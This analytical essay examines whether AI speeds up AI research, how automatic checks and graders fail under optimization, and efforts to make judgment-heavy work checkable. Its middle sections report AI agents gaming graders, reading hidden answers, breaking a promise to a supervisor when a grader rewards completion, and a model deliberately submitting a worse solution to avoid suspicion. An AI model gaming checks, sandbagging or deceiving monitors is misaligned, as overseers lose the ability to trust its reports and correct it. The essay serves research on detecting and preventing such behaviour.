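The same exclusion could greatly change a figure like 46%. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier finds a clear outcome for 60 of them. A 46% success rate on those 60 means about 28 successes. The overall success rate would be about 28% if the other 40 tasks all failed and about 68% if they all succeeded.

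OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a one-page plan takes far fewer tokens than a large program, so the small share doesn't show that agents plan badly, or even that researchers rarely ask them to plan.

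OpenAI also has anecdotal evidence that agents are good at troubleshooting, where it is often obvious whether a fix worked. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Questions in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers ask them instead. A researcher whose experiment runs again has little reason to ask a colleague, but may not notice if the agent's fix introduced a silent bug.

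### Epoch's work, judged by its own staff

Epoch AI's tests include work that its staff normally judge by reading it, such as research plans and graphic design. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues graded models against the written standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Each score was the percentage of items in the standards that the output met, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

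Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A program could have counted the missing answers, but somebody still had to notice that the experiment's setup had caused them.

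Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed chart generation from the evaluation and now partly automates it. Removing the task lowers the evaluation's average. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the average could stay flat even as models steadily improve.

By November, the ranking of the models had changed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. A laboratory relying on Epoch's index of benchmarks, where the two score about the same, would have expected them to do equally well.

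The models' weaknesses on research tasks were similar to those METR found. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference has little reason to revise its work unless something like a failing test shows an error.

The test covers one small organization, Epoch, whose graders knew what they wanted from each task. Another research group might accept some work that Epoch rejected. The comparison between defined and open-ended tasks is more convincing than the scores, because Epoch set the standard for both kinds of task.

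### When people still steer the code

An agent can write testable code and still need a person's help. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

This count doesn't show that AI would have failed at the other seven. A person may have stepped in to correct a bug, explain the change's purpose or comply with company rules. OpenAI's finding that people intervened in more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks has the same limitation, since a one-sentence answer counts as involvement just as an afternoon of repairs does.

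Both figures do count against the idea that a test suite is enough to automate a task. Tests can show whether code behaves as specified, but people often settle the specification as they go along. For instance, a researcher who asks for a faster data pipeline may decide only after seeing the first version that it should use less memory, even if that makes it slower. Both versions would pass the original tests.

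OpenAI's September report makes a similar distinction. The company says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### Anthropic's rate of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asks how much AI has sped up a whole company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributes most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's part in the research. (RSI stands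 for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.)

The public part of the case relies largely on an index of benchmark scores, which measures improvement on well-specified tasks. A company could double its progress on that index without getting better at choosing research directions, at least for a while.

A doubled rate also doesn't show that AI helped with hard-to-check work inside the company. Suppose 55% of Anthropic's research work became ten times faster and the other 45% stayed the same. By Amdahl's law, the whole would go about twice as fast:

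$$S = \frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/10} \approx 1.98$$

Faster coding, debugging and experiments could therefore account for the entire change. The calculation assumes that benchmark progress is proportional to the speed of research, which is doubtful because computing power and the difficulty of finding new ideas also change.

METR saw evidence that might help settle this question, but most of it isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. METR notes that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

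METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redacted parts, so outsiders can't check whether it covered planning or the interpretation of results. An analysis of those steps would be the most useful evidence on whether hard-to-check work is already slowing the company down.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

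In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that Anthropic has probably crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The estimate of about 2 supports her claim, but the range starts at 1.3, which leaves considerable doubt.

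### Is hard-to-check work simply harder?

Most of these results fit the prediction, but checkable and uncheckable tasks also differ in other ways. For example, hard-to-check tasks may be more difficult for reasons unrelated to checking. Researchers often try to account for this by comparing tasks that take people equally long, although the time a task takes people is a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI.

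Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty therefore increased much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time.

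METR's philosophy result is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since the task takes a person only minutes. Difficulty could still explain the result if it means something other than length, such as having to weigh considerations that have no common scale. But that explanation is circular unless someone can measure this kind of difficulty independently of how well models do.

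OpenAI's inference code is a better case for difficulty, because engineers can test the output and agents still usually fail.

### Missing context

An agent may also fail because it doesn't know what an experienced employee knows. Whether an evaluation is useful to METR depends on what METR has already tried, which results surprised its staff and what they hope to learn next. Some of that may not be written down.

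In Epoch's November test, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analyzing a data center, but no model reached the level it expects of an employee. Contractors usually have the relevant skills but know less about how the organization works. The two standards may therefore differ partly in how much context they require, though Epoch may simply expect more skill from its employees.

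Missing context could explain failures on checkable work too. An agent repairing a company's inference code may not know why an engineer chose an unusual memory layout two years earlier. The agent has to ask unless the tests cover the reason, in which case it finds out when a test fails.

Context explains less of the philosophy result, because an argument and its critique can fit on a page. An expert may have years of reading to draw on, but current models have also read a great deal of philosophy. A laboratory could test how much context matters by giving models the documents and conversations that a new employee receives, then measuring how much the gap shrinks.

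### Training on what developers can score

The effects of training and checkability are hard to separate because, according to verifier's law, checks help by letting developers train AI systems on them. However, developers train systems harder on some checkable tasks than on others.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of AI progress. Progress on three of them sped up around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in 2024. On these three measures, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. All three mainly test programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have deliberately worked to improve their models.

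The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration even though a program can score its tasks. Models have to submit working machine learning code in at most five attempts and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused recent training on such restricted conditions. These restrictions also make a check less useful during the task. The result is weak evidence for either explanation because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

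Models from different companies also have different strengths within checkable work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check answers in both fields, so checkability doesn't explain the difference, but the companies' choices about what to train on might.

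This suggests reading verifier's law as a claim about which tasks AI systems could be trained to do well. A good check lets a company train heavily on a task, but the company still has to build the practice problems and decide that the task is worth the computing power.

### Which tasks people delegate

OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand over, so changes in their choices can look like changes in the agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of simple tasks and 10% of complicated ones. If simple tasks make up a share $q$ of the delegated work, the overall success rate is

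$$0.7q + 0.1(1-q)$$

The success rate is about 23% when 22% of the tasks are simple, and 46% when 60% are. Researchers could therefore have doubled the success rate by learning which tasks to delegate, without any improvement in the agents.

OpenAI's other data make this unlikely to be the full explanation. In September the company reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower success rates. It also found that success rates had generally increased among tasks of similar estimated length. If tasks of each length also became more complicated, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

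What people choose to delegate could also explain some of the difference between types of work. Engineers may write the easy parts of inference code themselves, or finish them with a quick request that never becomes a separate task, and delegate mainly the problems they couldn't solve. Researchers may delegate nearly all monitoring, including nights when nothing goes wrong. The 25% and 79% would then describe very different selections of work.

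METR and Epoch avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks, and both found that models did worse on work that requires judgment. Together with the philosophy result, this is fairly good evidence that models do better on broad kinds of work that can be checked. Checkability is a poor guide to performance on individual tasks, as the inference code example shows, because difficulty and context can matter more.

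### An experiment on a fixed task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids several of these problems. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to do the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster.

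Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Participants chose neither the task nor the model, so the gain can't be explained by which tasks people delegate or by differences in task difficulty, though chance differences between participants could have contributed. As in Anthropic's speedup test, the result was scored with a timer, so the pilot doesn't show how much the newer model would help with judgment.

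A second experiment could give the same people and models a task that is harder to check, such as explaining why one training recipe works better than another. A much smaller gain from the newer model on that task would be stronger evidence for verifier's law than a comparison between unrelated jobs.

Scoring the second experiment would take far more work. METR can time a script whenever a participant changes it, but experts would have to read each draft of an explanation. With 20 participants each submitting a draft every two hours, the experts would have 80 drafts to grade. If three experts each spent half an hour on every draft, grading would take 120 hours in total.

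## How do automatic checks fail when systems optimize against them?

Comparing AI systems on checkable work assumes that work that passes a check is usually good. This can hold for ordinary attempts but stop holding when a system makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes.

### Rare successes make a good check unreliable

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If one attempt in ten is correct, then out of 1,000 attempts, all 100 correct answers pass and so do 9 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 92% of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in a thousand is correct, 1,000 attempts produce one correct answer and about ten wrong ones that pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct.

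With $p$ for the share of attempts that are correct and $\rho^+$ again for the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + \rho^+(1-p)}$$

| Attempts that are correct | Check accepts 10% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

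Making more attempts doesn't change these percentages, but it makes it more likely that at least one attempt passes. If a problem has no solution, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing an accepted answer. With 700 attempts, as many as Karpathy's agent made in two days, the chance is 99.9%. Rerunning training with a new seed shows whether a good result was luck, but a test suite that wrongly accepts a program will usually accept it again.

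Developers can estimate $\rho^+$ by running a check on answers they know to be wrong. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, did this with 1,480 wrong repairs, and its verifier rejected all of them. That result is still statistically compatible with a false-acceptance rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, if one attempt in a thousand is correct, only a third of the accepted repairs would be correct. The wrong repairs were also of only five kinds, such as a patch that changes nothing, and all of them left the original fault in place. The result therefore doesn't show how often the verifier would accept other kinds of wrong repair, which a system searching for a passing score can try.

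### What training does to a loophole

The arithmetic so far treats false acceptances as random. But a check could accept 1% of ordinary wrong answers because it accepts one particular wrong answer to every problem. A model that learns to give that answer will pass the check every time despite being wrong.

Training can spread such a trick quickly. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use a trick that always passes. The other 99% are honest attempts to do the task as intended, and one in ten of them passes. If each round of training made every kind of attempt more common in proportion to its pass rate, the trick's share would rise to 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. If only one in a thousand honest attempts passed, the trick's share would reach 91% after one round. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the trick still has a greater advantage on harder tasks because honest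 attempts pass less often.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this kind of change. If $z$ measures a trait of an attempt and $w$ its success, the average of the trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\text{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term, selection, means that a trait spreads if it tends to occur in successful attempts, whether or not it caused the success. The second covers how the trait changes as attempts pass it on. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the first term by tracking patterns of activity inside a model during training on school mathematics, where the reward depended only on correct answers. Patterns that correlated positively with reward at the start generally strengthened, and those that correlated negatively generally weakened.

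Studies disagree about how much false acceptances matter in practice. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work in which training tolerated up to 20% verifier noise, and other work in which training amplified gaming from a trace of contaminated data. These results may differ partly because of which wrong answers the check accepts. In the paper's own experiment, the verifier accepted the right answer plus some chosen wrong ones. The researchers kept the false-acceptance rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Sharing could suppress or amplify gaming. They recommend that audits look for accepted wrong answers that the model already gives to many problems, which makes sense because training can only reinforce what a model sometimes does.

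Researchers usually can't measure the damage from optimizing against a flawed verifier, because they don't know the true quality of every attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) solves this by using a task with an exact verifier, which scored every attempt while a 4-billion-parameter model trained against flawed ones. Compared with training on the exact verifier, training on one that erred toward accepting answers lowered the model's true reward in every replication run, and the drop was statistically significant in most of them. The model had learned to pad its answers, and an overall F1 score didn't reveal the padding. Most research tasks have no exact verifier, so a laboratory could miss the same problem.

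A rising training score can also mislead when the model isn't gaming the check. During training on office tasks, the score of *K2-Horizon*'s largest model rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but that score included penalties for faulty tool use. Without the penalties, it rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the gain came from a drop in penalties.

### How often agents game checks

By 2025, leading models were gaming checks on coding and optimization tasks, and Sakana AI had to correct its kernel results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 saved during a training run without safety training. On some tests, these versions looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. The tests were designed to bring out this behavior, and reading a grader isn't necessarily cheating.

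Better models still game automatic checks. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in 2026 before the model's release, than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On the kernel benchmark *SOL-ExecBench*, checks rejected 14.5% of agents' submissions as attempts to game the score.

*K2-Horizon* reports an audit of its largest model on 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. The tasks cover general computing, not machine learning research. The model passed 500 of 712 attempts, and a model judge flagged 24 of those passes as gaming. Counting them as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

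In 22 of the 24 cases, the agent had found the answer or other information it wasn't supposed to use, for example in leftover files or the benchmark's published solutions. In the other two, it made the tests pass without solving the task. In five of the 22, the agent copied a fix from the public project the task was based on. Copying a fix defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but an engineer with a real bug would be right to do it.

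These rates aren't comparable. The 24 flagged runs make up 4.8% of the passes but 3.4% of all attempts, and each study counted only the gaming it detected. The rates also depend on the tasks, since all 24 flagged runs came from ten of the 89 tasks.

### From exploiting a check to seeking reward

A model can learn a trick that works on one test suite, but it could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call this strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what they want.

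They therefore trained two copies of the same model on different descriptions of its grader, using thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

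| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it could look better behaved on a test that it expects to reward honesty. Before training on any of the documents, the model broke the promise about 87% of the time.

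A second honesty test gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little. The evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers found that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning in later versions explained the rise.

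All this comes from one training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with verifiers, and did not find it. This was a course project, and differences in the model or its training could explain the result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. Training on gaming itself does seem to push models in that direction. It raised the average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

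*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, offers an explanation of why such traits spread. Its framework splits the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it, so researchers can measure each one. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere. For example, if 1,000 practice problems come evenly from 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment has ten chances to earn a reward, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards has up to 1,000.

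*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking, the variety must be multiplied by about the same factor for it to dominate. A toy model can't show how often this happens in real training, but it suggests that training on more kinds of tasks, a common remedy for narrow tricks, could help reward-seeking take over.

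### Checks that are simply wrong

Many checks fail without any optimization. In January 2026, METR revised nearly a third of the task suite it had used for most of a year to measure time horizons. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to game.

Expert review doesn't catch every faulty test either. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they screened for SWE-bench Verified because the tests could reject valid solutions. It also reports that, a year later, other researchers found tests that accepted wrong patches in 26 of the 500 remaining tasks.

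Wrong answer keys cause the same trouble in training. *K2-Horizon* filtered out reasoning problems with an incorrect reference answer or several correct answers, because a verifier that relies on the reference answer rejects correct work on them. This can encourage gaming, because the model gets no reward for solving the problem.

Developers can find many of these faults before they use a check. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran benchmark verifiers on a reference solution, an empty attempt, and versions of the solution with a piece missing or an output file corrupted. They also deleted parts of a verifier to see whether any test case exposed the deletion. If none did, the test cases couldn't show whether that part worked. People then looked at every verdict that contradicted the intended one.

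### Remedies and their costs

Hiding tests keeps an agent from fitting its work to them. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, some of the official tests are public, so an agent could memorize their outputs. The benchmark therefore also uses altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen. It rebuilds the program from source, and the agent's code can't read the expected outputs or write to the file that holds the score. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any task, because the official tests ran in an environment the agent could change.

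A drawback of hidden tests is that an agent can't see what they require. *RoboDx* had to replace one that rejected a correct repair. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using model judges to look for hidden tests that relied on assumptions the task didn't support. Hidden tests also become less reliable, as held-out text does, if an agent keeps receiving their scores.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it rejects 90% of the wrong answers that passed the first check, but also 5% of the correct ones. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 9% to 49%. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the share hardly changes.

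In the *Beam* project, a model judge gave zero reward to submissions that passed the tests but that it considered to be gaming them. But once the judge affects the reward, training also favors attempts that deceive the judge. A model may also avoid looking suspicious. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might attract attention. Keeping one check out of training avoids rewarding such evasion, but that check can then only measure gaming.

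Models can easily write extra checks, but these aren't yet reliable. Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured how well such checks agreed with official verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, checks written by one model scored between 0.16 and 0.79, depending on the software around the model. On a set of terminal tasks, the best score was 0.47. The checks erred mainly by rejecting correct work, which wastes good results but lets fewer bad ones through.

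Human auditors can find kinds of gaming that nobody anticipated. If 4.8% of passing runs involve gaming, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading them at half an hour each takes 30 hours. If the rate is 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 runs and 1,500 hours. Since gaming is often concentrated in a few tasks, an auditor will usually do better by sampling runs from every task than by sampling at random from all runs. The auditor also has to recognize gaming when reading a run, which gets harder as the work gets more complex.

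Retiring a check is sometimes the only solution, as OpenAI decided with SWE-bench Verified. Old and new scores are then no longer comparable. When METR changed its task suite, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. New tasks and chance contributed to these shifts, so the shifts don't measure how wrong the old tasks were.

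### Does checkability depend on who is being checked?

Whether a task can be checked automatically depends on the system being checked as well as the task, though lists of research tasks usually treat it as a property of the task alone. In the false-acceptance arithmetic, 92% of the answers a check accepts from one system can be correct, compared with 9% of those the same check accepts from a weaker system. A stronger system may actually solve more tasks but also find loopholes that a weaker one would never find, and which effect is larger depends on the check.

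It also matters whether a system tries to do the task or only to pass the check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that some AIs may try to perform well only in ways that can be checked. Such an AI could make a training script faster because a timer measures its speed, but leave the code too confusing for the next researcher to change safely. A careful engineer working under the same timer might make the script both fast and clear. A laboratory that judged the AI by its speedups would overestimate the quality of its other work.

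One could argue that these are defects of particular checks, and that a task is checkable if a good enough check is possible. This argument is strongest for formal proofs, because a sound proof checker is about equally reliable no matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts it took. Grading programs in a separate environment also closes one loophole for every system. The argument is weakest for model judges, because a system can learn to persuade them. A check's reliability depends most on the system being checked when that system can change the check itself. Chen and colleagues single out systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review as especially consequential, but found few examples.

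Most research work lies between these extremes, and any rating of how checkable it is should include the conditions under which the rating holds. A kernel test that is adequate for an engineer who submits three programs may be inadequate for an agent that submits 10,000, and even less adequate for a model trained against it.

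## Can work that needs judgment be made checkable?

Programs can check kernels and bug fixes because people turned broad aims, such as making code faster or correct, into tests. Researchers are trying to do the same for work that experts now have to judge. They set numerical targets for open questions, break work into rubric items, build tasks from published papers, or write specifications that a proof checker can enforce.

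### A number for an open question

Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak models supervising strong ones turned the open question of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves into a task that can be scored. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger model for the more capable system.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) uses a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people prefer. The weak model labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels.

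The floor $F$ is how well the weak model does on its own. The ceiling $C$ is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. If the strong model reaches $S$ with only the weak model's supervision, the share of the gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S-F}{C-F}$$

For example, if the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean 64.6% accuracy, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

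Two researchers recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning four known methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned only a score. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training examples. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers.

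The 97% is somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions any number of times and so tuned their methods to the test data. Some also gamed the score, for example by changing one prediction at a time to find the correct labels. Results on new tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on judging math answers and 47% on judging code. On code, the researchers' best method recovered about half as much. The agents' second-best method recovered 75% on math but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

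### Poor transfer to a production model

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects the weak model's labels where they are likely to be wrong, which it estimates partly from how strongly the untrained strong model prefers one reply. On the production data, those preferences were too weak for the method to correct much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely.

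Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, calls the method tested in the trial the agents' most effective. But according to the full report, that method had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task, so the trial didn't test the one that reached 97%. One failed trial is weak evidence that none of the ideas would work at scale, but it fits the researchers' broader observation that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

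People had made the question checkable before the agents started. They chose a problem that Anthropic describes as unusually well suited to automation because success has a single objective measure. They picked the two models, collected the data and wrote the scoring rule. In the coding task, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at each difficulty level so that a model couldn't guess the answer from the difficulty alone.

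The score also depends on correct labels, which the researchers needed to calculate the ceiling. The experiment represents people supervising a system that knows more than they do, and those people would often lack such labels. Without them, they couldn't measure how much of the gap a method had closed, and would have to trust the method because it had worked on questions they could answer.

### Several targets at once

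In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and going along with a user's mistaken beliefs. They measured each behavior with three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements, so it scored zero if any one benchmark failed to improve. An evaluator also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's general abilities.

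Across 1,601 attempts, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behavior. For all ten behaviors, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize, which suggests that the variety of benchmarks mattered.

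A trial closer to production also did better than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The scores came from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here the agent had optimized against it, so the 65% may overstate the improvement.

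This approach covers only behavior that people know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and an agent can't test hundreds of fixes if each test takes that long.

### Training with rubric rewards

Much research work has no single number to improve, but an expert can often list what good work would contain. A rubric for an experiment plan might include items for a control, repeated runs and a test of a rival explanation. PaperBench graded replications with this kind of rubric. A developer can also have a model score each item and use the weighted average as a training reward.

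If all of a model's plans fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same score, so the model can't learn anything from it. A rubric can still score the better plans higher, even though they failed.

Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey describes rubrics as a middle ground between formal verifiers and a model judge's free-form opinion. Some of the work it covers replaces a single training score with feedback tied to rubric items. In other work, models write the rubrics, and researchers are closing the gap between these and rubrics written by experts. The survey also cites an influential result from mathematics, in which rewarding correct steps worked better than rewarding only correct final answers, partly because a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. This supports judging work in pieces, but it is much easier to tell whether a step in a calculation is correct than whether an experiment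 is worth running.

According to the survey, no method for tasks without a checkable answer is yet nearly as reliable as running code. Adding up rubric items can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a plan compares two training recipes but trains them on different data. It could still score 90% on a rubric with ten equally weighted items, even though the comparison is worthless. Whoever writes the rubric could make the item on matching data compulsory, but would first have to recognize which mistakes ruin an experiment rather than merely weaken it.

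### Building tasks from published papers

Published papers contain questions, methods and results, so they are a natural source of checkable tasks. An environment built from a machine learning paper could give an agent the code and data that existed before the paper, then reward it for matching or beating the published result. The agent would have to find its own method, and a program could score the outcome.

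*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this process in computational biology, materials science and medical imaging. The system extracts the steps of an analysis from papers and existing benchmarks, then writes a question, data files and a reference answer. In one task, the agent receives a table of ion sizes and a file of classification rules and has to predict a compound's crystal structure. The agent has to work out which ratios to calculate.

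Several AI agents then attempt each task. A model judge checks whether the answer is well defined and looks for shortcuts, such as a single tool output that reveals the answer. The system uses this feedback to revise the task. Agents' accuracy on the finished tasks was 22.4 percentage points lower than on human-written ones in biology and 25.5 points lower in materials science. Lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the tasks are better, since wrong reference answers would also lower it. But the new tasks also received higher average quality ratings in all three fields.

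Kim and colleagues built these tasks to evaluate agents, not to train them. Reinforcement learning needs the same ingredients, but being able to make hard test questions doesn't show that training on them would make a model a better researcher.

Papers also leave out most failures. If a team tries 30 ideas and publishes the one that worked, a task based on the paper always has a solution. An agent trained only on such tasks gets no practice at recognizing when a question is a dead end. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Their agents automatically recorded every failed idea, and such records could help train later agents. But the records would cover only questions that people had given to agents.

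### Does skill carry over to work without a check?

Developers may not need a check for every task if training on checkable work also improves judgment. There is better evidence that training on one checkable task helps with another. *K2-Horizon* reports that, for its models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, training to write code worked better when it started from a version already trained on mathematics. Its largest model was made by merging experts trained separately in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. A verifier scored the outcome in each area, so this result doesn't show that such training helps with work that has no check.

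Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks had no clear specification, and the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like. The models improved greatly at checkable work over the same period, which is consistent with skill carrying over from checkable to open-ended work. But the developers may also have trained them directly on open-ended tasks, and a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded.

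METR's and Epoch AI's results suggest that skill at checkable tasks has only partly carried over to tasks that need judgment, since models that excel at programming still do worse on the latter. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that models trained on their own output improve where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and do worse elsewhere.

Anthropic hopes to use weak-to-strong methods to extend training to work that needs judgment. If agents found a method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train models to evaluate "fuzzier" tasks, such as planning a research project. This is uncertain because one method improved results in math but made them worse in code. The researchers could see that failure because both tasks had correct answers. A similar failure would be much harder to see with research plans.

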